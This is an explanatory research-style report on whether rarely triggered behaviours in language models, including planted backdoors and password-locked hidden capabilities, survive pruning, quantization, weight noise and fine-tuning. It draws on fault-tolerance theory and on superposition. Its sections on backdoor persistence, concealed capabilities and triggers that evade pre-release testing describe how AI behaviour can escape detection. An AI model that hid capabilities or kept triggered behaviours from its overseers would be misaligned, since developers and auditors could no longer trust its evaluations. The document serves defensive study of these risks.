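# Can rarely triggered capabilities survive pruning and noise when stored redundantly in superposition?

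## The question and the ideas it depends on

A rarely triggered capability is something a neural network can do that only a very small share of inputs sets off. As a harmless example, suppose a language model answers in the language of the question unless the prompt contains a certain string of eight characters, which makes it answer in French. The string is the trigger, meaning the input pattern that sets off the behaviour, and it occurs in about one prompt in a million. Suppose someone who has never heard of the string then compresses the model to fit on a phone, adds small random errors to its internal numbers, or trains it further on customer-service transcripts. Does the string still make the model answer in French?

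*Gaperon* (2025) describes models much like this one, a family of open French-English language models whose developers hid 25,600 doctored documents among two to four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Each document began in English, contained three particular Latin words and continued in French, and each appeared only once in training. When the developers tested the Latin words on 1,000 new documents, the version with 8 billion weights switched to French 98.9 percent of the time, and the version with 1.5 billion did so 91.2 percent of the time. A triggered behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model is called a backdoor, and these percentages are its attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces its intended output.

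A change of language is harmless and convenient to study. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which uses a similar switch from English to German, explains that a sudden switch to German is noticeable at any stage of training. A harmful backdoor would not stand out before safety training, because at that stage a model completes harmful prompts harmfully even without the trigger.

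The question about the string is two questions, which may have different answers. Could a network store such a behaviour robustly enough that it still works after ordinary damage? Do the networks people actually train store it that way?

### Weights, neurons and features

A neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The procedure runs in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the simplest designs, it then replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.1, and a bias of −0.2, the activation is 0.1. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations are recomputed for each input. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a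 Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model has 32 layers and carries 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next for each token of text.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the string is present". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. When the feature is active, the network adds an arrow in that direction, and the arrow is longer when the feature is stronger. If every feature's arrow were at right angles to all the others, a layer of 4,096 neurons could hold at most 4,096 features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some arrows overlap instead of being at right angles.

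The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Feature A is "the string is present", B is "the text is about cooking" and C is "the text is a contract". Their arrows are (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), each at 120 degrees to the other two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows to represent red, green and blue. The layer stores an input as the sum of the active features' arrows. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the two products.

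| Active features | Stored pair | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| B | (−½, 0.87) | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| A and B | (½, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only B is active, A reads −½, even though the string A detects is not in the text. This error is called interference, which is the amount that active features add to another feature's reading because they share neurons with it. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the error here, so the readings are exact when only one feature is active at a time. When A and one other feature are active, A reads ½ instead of 1. When all three are active, the stored pair is the same as for an empty input, so later computation cannot distinguish the two inputs.

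So the arrangement helps only if features are seldom active together. Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two features that share a single neuron, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. If each is active independently with probability p, sharing causes errors only when both are active, and the total expected error is 2p². Storing one feature and dropping the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. A feature triggered by one prompt in a million barely affects the rest of the network because it so rarely interferes with its neighbours. But its neighbours may well be active whenever it appears, in which case its own value is read less accurately.

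Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features and found that training produces such arrangements, including triangles, when the features are rare enough. When the features were common, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions and ignored the rest. The researchers thought it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

In wide layers each single overlap can be much smaller than the triangle's ½. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a classical bound that says the largest overlap among n arrows of length 1 in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For three arrows in two dimensions the bound is exactly ½, so no arrangement improves on the triangle. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.015. But small overlaps can add up, and a hundred active neighbours at 0.015 each could contribute as much as 1.5,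 which is more than the signal itself.

A network stores features and also derives new ones from them ("the string is present, so the next word should be French"). Computation in superposition means performing more operations on features than there are neurons. For this, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, require every reading of a feature to be within a small error ε of its true value, 0 or 1, on every input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) observe in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features share neurons, the weights between them are shared too. In their simplest example, two features sit at opposite ends of one dimension, and a single weight of 2 doubles both.

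Redundancy, written r, is the number of neurons or weights that carry the same signal. It uses up neurons that superposition would save, but a network can have both if each neuron carries a little of many features and each feature is spread across many neurons. There is a hint of this in the Gaperon model, where no single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) accounts for more than about 3 percent of the French trigger's effect in the early layers.

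### Four ways to change the weights

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole components, and the sparsity level is the share of weights set to zero. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights anywhere in the network, from structured pruning, which removes parts defined by the architecture. The crudest rule, used in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. *ACE-Compression* (2026) uses a more careful method, SparseGPT, in two forms. One fixes only the overall sparsity level, and the other zeroes two of every four consecutive weights. SparseGPT chooses pruned weights W̃ to keep ‖WX − W̃X‖² small, where W is the layer's original weights and X is a batch of sample inputs, so that the layer's outputs on the sample change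 as little as possible.

If the sample does not contain the eight-character string, a weight that matters only when the string is present adds nothing to the formula's sum, so deleting it carries no penalty. A weight that also serves common features does add to the sum, so the method tends to keep it. Sharing neurons with common features might therefore protect a rare behaviour from pruning, even though nobody intended it to. Much of what follows concerns whether this happens in practice.

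Quantization rounds weights to a small set of values. Four bits allow 16 values, such as −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. A weight of 0.234 then becomes 0.2, and no weight within the range moves by more than 0.05. Developers usually round the weights after training, but they can also simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts. Quantization moves nearly every weight a little, while pruning moves some weights all the way to zero and may leave the others unchanged. Both methods set the smallest weights to zero, since a weight of 0.03 also rounds to 0.

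Weight noise is random numbers added to a model's weights, typically drawn from a bell curve whose width sets the strength of the noise. Few people have a commercial reason to add noise to a finished model, but researchers do it to study how the model works. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) mentions work by Tice and colleagues that uses noise to bring out concealed abilities.

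Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the error on that batch. A weight that didn't affect the error stays the same, apart from any weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. If the transcripts never contain the string, fine-tuning exerts no direct pressure on the French behaviour, and any harm to it is a side effect of changes made for other reasons.

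### Untargeted damage and targeted removal

All the changes in the phone example are untargeted damage, meaning that whoever makes them does not know where the behaviour is stored. Such damage need not be random. SparseGPT uses a careful procedure to select which weights to set to zero, but that procedure uses no information about the string. Targeted removal changes weights that someone has identified as supporting the behaviour, so it needs far smaller changes if the identification is right. Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a finished model, falls between the two because the person doing it knows what to remove but often not where it is stored.

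Even when a feature's location is known, removing it can damage other features that share that location. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built small networks that represent 16 features with four neurons, with two of the features, A and B, pointing in exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction reduced detection of B from 0.853 to 0.499, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the network to stop reporting B did not affect A, but it left B in the network. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised detection of B from 0.504 to 0.820.

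That recovery depended on freezing the part of the network that forms the representation. When they trained that part too, restoring the bias did not help (0.501), and a separate classifier used to detect B inside the network did barely better than chance.

### A missing capability and one that does not show

When a capability does not appear in a model's output, there are therefore at least two possible explanations: the model may lack it, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant terms. A model exhibits a capability if it performs the task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the answer. The capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not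 know such a prompt. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires ruling out every reasonable prompt, so absence is much harder to establish than presence.

Greenblatt and colleagues made models that perform well only when a password appears in the prompt and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the good performance without the password. Depending on the examples used, fine-tuning can destroy a behaviour or uncover a hidden one.

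Dingeto distinguishes concealed abilities from erased ones with a test that does not change the weights. If a prompt, password or trigger brings the ability back, the model was concealing it, and if none does, the ability counts as erased. In models trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger appeared, the right answer could still be read from the internal activations 85 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for questions the model could not answer at all. After unlearning, the rate fell to that lower level. But Dingeto grants that light fine-tuning can bring back some of what unlearning erased. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a state between suppressed outputs and true removal, in which the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable.

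In the French example, the link between the string and French is rarely used, but the ability to write French is used constantly. If compression breaks the link, the model ignores the string but still writes French perfectly well. That hardly matters for French, but it matters a good deal for a dangerous skill, because the model may still have the skill even though the usual trigger no longer works.

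### Why the answer matters

If rare behaviours survive ordinary damage, a developer who wants to remove one has to find it first, and will have trouble confirming that it is gone. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests before release typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. If the trigger string appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 ordinary prompts has about one chance in a thousand of including it, and a 95 percent chance takes about three million prompts. At a billion prompts a day, the behaviour would still appear about a thousand times daily. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that, in general, n random samples give almost no information about events much rarer than one in n.

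Jones and colleagues get round this in part by extrapolating from queries that already evoke the unwanted behaviour with some small probability. This may not work for an exact string, since prompts that lack it need not make the French answer any likelier. Guessing the string is also impractical, because eight lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) states that nothing in its model's ordinary behaviour reveals the planted phrase.

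If rare behaviours are fragile, the compression that companies already use to save memory and money would also remove some of the unwanted ones, such as backdoors. This could only be a partial safeguard, because anyone who holds the uncompressed original still has the behaviour intact. Compression might also remove useful rare behaviours, such as a correct answer about an obscure drug interaction or a refusal that only an unusual request calls for.

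### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results on unreliable circuits and on shared neurons help show what a network could do. One result is that computation of any length can be made reliable if the error rate of each component is below a certain level, called the noise threshold. But these proofs apply to systems where a designer can choose every connection, and they don't show whether training would find such a design.

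Toy networks come closer, since training sets their weights and the researcher, who defined the features, knows exactly what to look for. But they are small, with four hidden neurons rather than 4,096. Compressed language models are large enough, but the benchmarks people run on them mostly measure common abilities, so a score can hold steady while a rare ability disappears.

Planted backdoors have a known trigger, unlike natural rare behaviours, so a researcher can measure the attack success rate before and after any kind of damage. However, backdoors are deliberately trained in, with 25,600 examples in Gaperon's case, and an ability that a model picked up from a handful of documents may be less robust. Deliberate attempts at removal are the most direct test of what a developer can achieve. A failed attempt shows that the method missed something, but even after a successful one, a different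 prompt or a few steps of further training might still bring the capability back.

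## Theory: reliable computation from unreliable gates

Storing a rare behaviour robustly in a network is a special case of the older problem of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Von Neumann (1952) gave this problem its mathematical form in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. His machines consist of noisy gates. A gate takes a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces one output by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A noisy gate gives the wrong output with a fixed small probability e, regardless of its inputs and what the other gates do.

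Errors accumulate quickly if nothing corrects them. The chance that at least one of L gates fails is at most L × e, a bound that Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, calls uninformative for large L. With e = 0.01, it reaches 1 at 100 gates. A single output also cannot be more accurate than the gate that produces it, so "reliable" has a modest meaning here. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, require only that the output's probability of error never exceed some fixed level below one half, for any function and any input. A small bias toward the right answer is enough, because a user can run the machine many times and take the most common output.

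### Voting with gates that also fail

Von Neumann's remedy is to compute each result three times on separate gates and pass the three results through a majority gate, which outputs the value that at least two of them share. The majority gate is as noisy as the others, so voting helps only if it removes more error than it adds.

Let p be the probability that any one of the three copies is wrong, and suppose that they go wrong independently. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability m = 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

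p′ = (1 − e)m + e(1 − m) = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

For e = 0.01 and p = 0.1, m is 0.028 and p′ is about 0.037. If three independent signals of that quality enter another vote, the error falls to 0.014, and after a few more votes it settles near 0.0103, barely above the voting gate's own error rate. Noisier gates behave differently:

| Gate error e | Start | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | Eventually |
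|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.0106 | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.217 | 0.272 | 0.309 | 0.337 | 0.5 |

At e = 0.1, the votes raise this signal's error slightly, to 14.6 percent, and then hold it there for as long as the computation lasts. At e = 0.2, the error drifts up to one half, where the output carries no information.

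The change happens at e = 1/6. Setting p′ = p gives the error levels that a vote leaves unchanged, ½ and ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e))). A good signal settles at the level below ½, which is roughly e + 3e² for small e. As e rises to 1/6, the square root shrinks to zero and all three levels merge at ½. A signal only slightly better than a coin flip, with p = ½ − d, shows roughly why. A perfect vote would multiply the advantage d by about 3/2, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2e. The signal gains only if (3/2)(1 − 2e) > 1, so e must be less than 1/6.

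### From keeping a signal to computing with it

The formula applies only if the three inputs fail independently and are copies that would agree if nothing failed. A gate used for computation rather than voting combines different signals, so one wrong input may be enough to make the output wrong. For such a gate, von Neumann could only bound the error by e + 3p, which is always larger than p. Each computing step adds error, which a later vote has to remove.

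Allowing for this, his rigorous proof works only for e below 0.0073. The procedure also roughly triples the number of gates with each additional layer of depth, a factor of about 59,000 for ten layers. Von Neumann called it impractical and turned to a method he named multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of r wires, where r is the redundancy. The bundle counts as 1 if nearly all its wires carry 1, and as 0 if nearly none do.

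Each computation on bundles can increase the share of wrong wires. In von Neumann's example, each bundle has five wires, of which one may be wrong, and a majority operation receives two bundles with four wires on and a third with none on. The output bundle may have only three wires on, which counts as neither 1 nor 0. A restoring step therefore follows each computing step and sends the wires through majority gates in groups of three. If 21.2 percent of the wires are wrong, perfect restoring gates reduce the share to 11.6 percent, the largest reduction in percentage points that a single step can make. Von Neumann also shuffled the wires between steps, because wires that branch from the same gate share its error and a majority vote among them can't correct it.

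The error-correcting steps in this alternation can add only moderate depth. In Pippenger's version, one correcting step per computing step is enough for gates that fail up to 1.6 percent of the time, so the computation takes about twice as long. For gates that fail 0.1 percent of the time (e = 0.001), Hajek and Weller (1991) report in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that it is enough for roughly 31 percent of all steps to be correcting steps, while the best proven minimum was only 0.2 percent.

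### Noise thresholds

The exact limits that later authors found apply mostly to formulas. In a general circuit, one gate's output can feed many other gates. In a formula it feeds only one, so a result that two gates need must be computed twice. This takes more gates but simplifies the mathematics, because separate branches share no gates and their errors are independent. Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits can tolerate any noise level that formulas can. An impossibility proof for formulas, however, does not automatically apply to circuits.

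Hajek and Weller proved that formulas of three-input gates can compute reliably if e is below 1/6 and cannot if it is 1/6 or more. In their impossibility proof, a formula that depends on very many inputs must place at least one of them far from the output, so that input's value has to pass through a long chain of gates. Once e reaches 1/6, no three-input gate preserves the value better than a majority gate, and even with majority gates the chance of recovering it correctly falls toward 1/2 as the chain gets longer.

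For two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and which suffice to build any logical function, Evans and Pippenger (1998), in a paper with the same title as Hajek and Weller's, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.089. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that no other choice of two-input gates does better in formulas, and conjectured the same for circuits. Evans and Schulman settled the case of formulas whose gates have any odd number k of inputs. Their threshold is

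½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This gives 1/6 for three inputs, 0.233 for five and about 0.438 for 101.

A neuron with 4,096 inputs resembles a many-input gate, and the threshold for k = 4,097 is about 0.49. But this high threshold comes from voting among independent copies of one signal, so a neuron whose inputs all carry different information does not benefit from it.

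For circuits in general, *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) presents Evans and Schulman's 1999 proof that reliable computation with k-input gates requires a gate error probability below ½ − 1/(2√k). This limit is about 0.211 for three-input gates, so it remained open whether circuits could compute reliably at error probabilities between 1/6 and 0.211.

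The thresholds in these results mainly constrain the correcting steps. Oestereich and Galvão (2018) note in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* that only the voting gates in Hajek and Weller's scheme have to meet the threshold, while the computing gates may have any error rate below one half. The results also make the peculiar assumption that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability, e. Unger (2010) remarks that a manufacturer would then have to produce unreliable gates in a reliable way. Hajek and Weller acknowledge this problem and cite a weaker guarantee, for e below 0.08415, that still holds when some gates have error rates below e.

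Using more than two signal values can also increase noise tolerance. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) adds a third symbol that marks a suspected error, which raises the noise that two-input gates can tolerate from 0.089 to 1/6.

### The price in gates

Pippenger reports that if N perfect gates can compute a function, order N log N noisy gates are enough to compute it reliably. Von Neumann had argued this informally, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved it. The logarithm appears because the chance that a bundle fails falls exponentially with its width r. With N bundles, each must be about N times less likely to fail than if there were only one, and adding a multiple of log N to r achieves that.

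Pippenger showed that almost all functions of n bits can be computed reliably with only a constant factor more gates, but these functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise. A simple test on many inputs, such as a check for a trigger, needs far fewer gates, so this result may not apply to it.

Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, proved that some functions require the logarithmic factor. One is parity, which is whether an odd number of the n inputs are 1. About n perfect gates can compute it, but noisy circuits need at least order n log n. The proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires, each of which flips its bit with some probability d. If the circuit reads an input over m wires, all m flip with probability dᵐ, and nothing later can recover the bit. For 64 inputs and d = 0.01, the chance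 of losing at least one bit is 47 percent with one wire per input. With two wires per input, the chance that both flip for some input is 0.6 percent. To keep such losses rare as n grows, m has to grow like log n.

Parity is an extreme case because flipping any input bit changes the answer. More generally, a function's sensitivity s is the largest number of bits in any one input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Gács and Gál (1994) proved in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates* that reliably computing a function with sensitivity s takes at least order s log s noisy gates.

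### A trigger detector

A circuit can recognize the eight-character string from the French example by comparing the input with the string bit by bit. At eight bits per character, this takes 64 comparisons, each of which outputs 1 for a match. The string is present if all 64 outputs are 1, so the detector is an AND of n = 64 bits, which 63 perfect two-input gates can compute.

When all n bits are 1, flipping any of them changes the output of AND, so its sensitivity is n. Pippenger and colleagues noted that AND is sensitive at this one input but that their parity proof does not cover it. The stronger theorem does, and *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* states explicitly that a noisy network for the AND of n bits needs at least order n log n gates. But the redundancy per bit grows slowly, since going from a 64-bit trigger to a 4,096-bit one only doubles the logarithm. The number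 of gates needed is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to think that a large network could not protect a trigger detector.

Without correction, a balanced tree of 63 AND gates with e = 0.01 detects the string only 55 percent of the time when it is present, because a failure at almost any gate turns the output to 0. A three-way vote after each of the tree's six levels keeps the error at about 1.4 percent or less, so detection rises to 98.6 percent. The corrected detector takes 37,324 gates when built as a formula, because a formula has to recompute everything for each voter. Von Neumann's bundles avoid this recomputation and take about 2,500 gates, with 20 wires per bundle and a computing step and a restoring step for each original gate.

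The detector's sensitivity is high at the trigger and low almost everywhere else. On ordinary text many of the 64 results are 0, so flipping one of them doesn't change the output. A detector so damaged that it always outputs 0 is still right on 999,999 prompts in a million. The theory's definition of reliability suits this problem because it requires a low error rate on every input, including the trigger. An average over ordinary prompts would not measure errors on the trigger.

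Noise can also cause false alarms. If a noisy last gate outputs a 1 on one percent of ordinary prompts, false alarms outnumber real triggers by about 10,000 to one, and the behaviour is no longer rare. For it to stay rare, the answer has to depend on many output wires together.

### Noisy neurons

Neurons in a network carry continuous values, so noise shifts them instead of flipping them between 0 and 1. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, asked whether networks of noisy neurons can also compute with arbitrarily small error. In their model, each neuron's output receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and each connection fails with probability f.

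Von Neumann's method needs little change to handle neuron failures. Zlokapa and colleagues model a failed neuron as one that outputs 0, and they replace the majority of three copies with the median because copies with continuous values rarely agree exactly. If the copies read 2.0, 2.1 and 0, the median is 2.0 and the failure has no effect. They compute the median with ordinary neurons that replace negative results with zero, and these neurons can also fail. In simulations, the threshold for this construction is about 3.72 percent.

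Gaussian noise is harder to remove than bit errors. Averaging r copies reduces noise of width σ only to σ/√r, so making it 100 times smaller takes 10,000 copies. With bits, each additional copy reduces the error by a constant factor. If copying were the only protection against Gaussian noise, the overhead would therefore grow as a power of the required accuracy. The definition of fault tolerance that Zlokapa and colleagues use allows it to grow only as a power of the logarithm of that accuracy.

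They use a grid code instead, modelled on how certain cells in the mammalian brain represent an animal's location. The code stores a number as its positions within several repeating cycles of different lengths. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, for example, the number 17 leaves remainders 2, 2 and 3, so the neurons store the fractions 2/3, 2/5 and 3/7. To decode them, the network scores each candidate number by adding up, across the cycles, the cosine of the angle between the stored position and the candidate's position. Without noise, 17 scores 3 and 16 scores only 0.43. The highest-scoring wrong candidates between 0 and 104 are 2 and 32, which match 17 in two of the three cycles and score 2.62. Adding cycles widens such gaps, so moderate noise on every position seldom changes which number scores highest. The network then re-encodes the highest-scoring number, which removes the noise accumulated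 so far.

Their theorem says that a network of faulty neurons can simulate any logical formula of N perfect gates with error probability at most ε, using order N log(N/ε) neurons, provided that σ and f are each below a certain nonzero threshold. The theorem limits how many connections a neuron may have. The number of cycles each value needs is approximately

M ≈ e^(aσ²) (1 + 2σ²) log(1/ε)

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and a is a constant that does not depend on the noise. Accuracy is cheap in this formula, since going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles M. Noise is expensive, because M grows exponentially with σ². Plain repetition becomes useful again at this point: repeating each cycle's neurons R times divides σ² by R in the exponent. With 10 cycles and 3,000 repetitions, Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the design tolerates σ of about 1.4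 and f of about 0.7. Their estimates for real brain cells are about 0.5 for each.

So a neural network can in principle protect a computation against severe noise. But the construction corrects only values from a known discrete set, because the decoder has to choose among candidates. This works for a feature that is either present or absent, but if a feature's exact strength matters, any detail between the candidates is lost. The proof also relies on specially chosen weights, and the decoder uses sine and cosine neurons, which ordinary language models lack.

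### Random failures and permanent defects

The theory assumes a designer who knows the noise in advance and decides where to put the votes. According to Tan (2024), the constructions must fit the particular components, although the principles of storing data redundantly and correcting errors throughout the computation stay the same.

Keeping noise below the threshold is a stricter condition than a rare behaviour needs, because the threshold applies to computations of unbounded length, while a language model might have 32 layers. In the table above, gates with e = 0.2 are past the threshold, yet the signal is still right 66 percent of the time after four votes. A behaviour that passes through only a few vulnerable steps could survive noise that would make any long computation unreliable.

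Pruning also differs from the faults in von Neumann's model, where gates can fail anew each time they operate. Gács (1986) observes that stored information in such a machine decays unless something actively maintains it. A pruned weight is missing on every run, but the damage doesn't get worse. If the damage is random, this difference matters little for a single pass through the network, because each gate operates only once. The theory's error probability then becomes the share of damaged networks in which the behaviour fails.

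Whether a defect is permanent matters more when the network receives the same input, or a similar one, again. Running the network several times and taking a majority vote cannot correct an error caused by a defect that is present in every run. A language model also reuses its weights for every token it writes, so a defect that spoils one word of a French answer may well spoil the next.

On the other hand, an engineer can locate a permanent defect and work around it. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Defect tolerance*, study chips in which testing equipment finds the faulty parts after manufacture and switches connect spares in their place. Knowing where the faults are greatly reduces the redundancy needed. To survive any two defects among three parts, simple duplication needs two spares for each part, six in all. If the parts come in only two types, their design needs only four spares,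 with suitable wiring. When every part is of a different type, no design needs fewer spares than duplication.

Retraining a model after pruning loosely resembles this testing and rewiring. Examples without the trigger string provide no direct training signal for its detector, so a developer who does not know the trigger will repair the common behaviours but leave the triggered one protected only by its existing redundancy. Someone who planted the trigger could also test for the triggered behaviour and repair it.

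A more serious mismatch is that pruning follows a rule. Suppose 20 weights carry copies of the same rare signal and pruning removes half of all weights. If it chose them at random, the chance of losing all 20 copies would be about one in a million. If it removes the smallest weights, and all 20 are in the smaller half, every copy is lost. The failures are no longer independent, as voting requires, so adding more copies of the same size would not help.

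Some theorems cover faults chosen by an adversary. In *Combinatorial Methods in Boolean Function Complexity*, Gál lets the adversary disable a small constant fraction of the gates at every level. This can cut off some inputs entirely, so Gál requires only a "loose" computation. The circuit must be correct on every input with one of the two answers, but on inputs with the other answer only when they are well away from the boundary. Order n gates are enough to do this for any function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND. So a circuit can recognize a trigger despite deliberately placed damage, as long as it may also respond to strings very close to the trigger. Protecting an approximate trigger therefore takes fewer gates than protecting an exact one, which requires order n log n gates even when the faults are random.

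*On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* (Kleitman et al., 1997) studies a milder type of fault, the short circuit, in which a gate passes on one of its inputs instead of computing anything. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* shows how to build formulas that still work when an adversary who knows the input corrupts almost a tenth of the gates on every path from input to output. Deleting a whole layer of a language model has a comparable effect, because each layer adds its result to a running total, which passes through unchanged if the layer is removed.

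None of these thresholds translates directly into a sparsity level. Setting half of a network's weights to zero is not equivalent to using gates with e = 0.5, because a neuron that loses a small weight may produce almost the same output. A neuron that detects a feature fails in the theory's sense when the combined change in its inputs moves the result to the wrong side of the point where the neuron switches on. How often that happens depends on how much of the signal the lost weights carried and how far the signal was from that point before pruning.

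## Theory: computing with features that share neurons

Von Neumann's bundles and the grid code give each signal its own wires or neurons. A network with more features than neurons can't do this, so its redundancy has to come from neurons that also carry other signals. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) contrasts storing features this way with computing new ones. If few features are active at once, the number that d neurons can store grows exponentially with d, but for the tasks the paper studies, the number of new features that d neurons can compute grows no faster than about d².

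### Readings that the next layer can use

The next layer can compute with a feature only if it can read that feature. Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be accurate to within ε, which means that |r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x, where f(x) is the feature's true value, a(x) is the list of activations and r is a list of reading weights. Linear separability is a weaker condition. It requires only that some r give every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it, however small the difference.

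Suppose an input consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, and the features are "the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive". Both features are separable. But any layer produces almost the same activations for a positive and a negative number that are close enough to zero, such as 0.0001 and −0.0001 when the weights are moderate. So no layer can output a value near 1 for every positive number and near 0 for every negative one. Hänni and colleagues also state that, after another layer, the AND of the two features is not even separable. Their example does not support this, because three neurons are enough to compute the smaller of the two numbers, which is positive exactly when both are. The problem is that no gap separates the positive cases from the negative ones, so a tiny error can flip the answer.

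If each reading is accurate to within ε, the sum of two readings is at least 2 − 2ε when both features are present and at most 1 + 2ε otherwise. For ε = 0.05 these limits are 1.9 and 1.1, so a threshold of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.4 on each side. This margin is how much more error the gate can tolerate before its answer changes.

Interference keeps ε from reaching zero. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove that once features far outnumber neurons, every linear reading has a worst-case error of at least order 1/√d, whatever its weights. They also measured mean squared interference in 40 published sets of directions from language models and found it 0.6 to 20 percent above the theoretical minimum. Random directions nearly attain that minimum, so proofs that assume them are slightly optimistic about real models.

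The interference from several active features partly cancels. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as √(s/d) for s active features with random directions. A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions contribute about 0.16, roughly a tenth of the 1.5 they would contribute if each overlapped by 0.015 and none of the overlaps cancelled. Someone who knows the directions can still choose a combination of features whose interference adds up. Computing pairwise ANDs correctly on every such combination takes a width of order s² log m for m features, compared with order s log m for random combinations.

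### Every pair at once

The main example in Hänni and colleagues' theory is the universal AND, a layer from which a later neuron can read the AND of any two of m features. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two features, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

The compact design connects each feature to each neuron at random, with probability p and weight 1, and gives every neuron a bias of −1. A neuron then outputs the number of active features that feed it, minus 1, or zero if there are none. To read the AND of a pair, a later neuron averages the outputs of all the neurons that both features feed. With 10,000 neurons, 1,000 features and p = 0.1, each neuron receives about 100 features, and each pair has about 100 neurons in common. If three features are active, the readings are on average:

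| Active features | Correct AND | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the pair and one other | 1 | 1.1 |
| One of the pair and two others | 0 | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.65 separates these cases, although a pair that happens to share many of its neurons with a third feature may have a larger reading error. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m common neurons. For large m, the chance that any pair has a large error is then negligible. With a fixed number of active features, the reading error is of order log² m/√d, so the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows as m². For 1,000 features, log⁴ m is about 2,300, but the formula leaves out constant factors. It also assumes that the input features arrive on separate lines. If they share neurons, reading them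 adds errors and the layer has to be wider.

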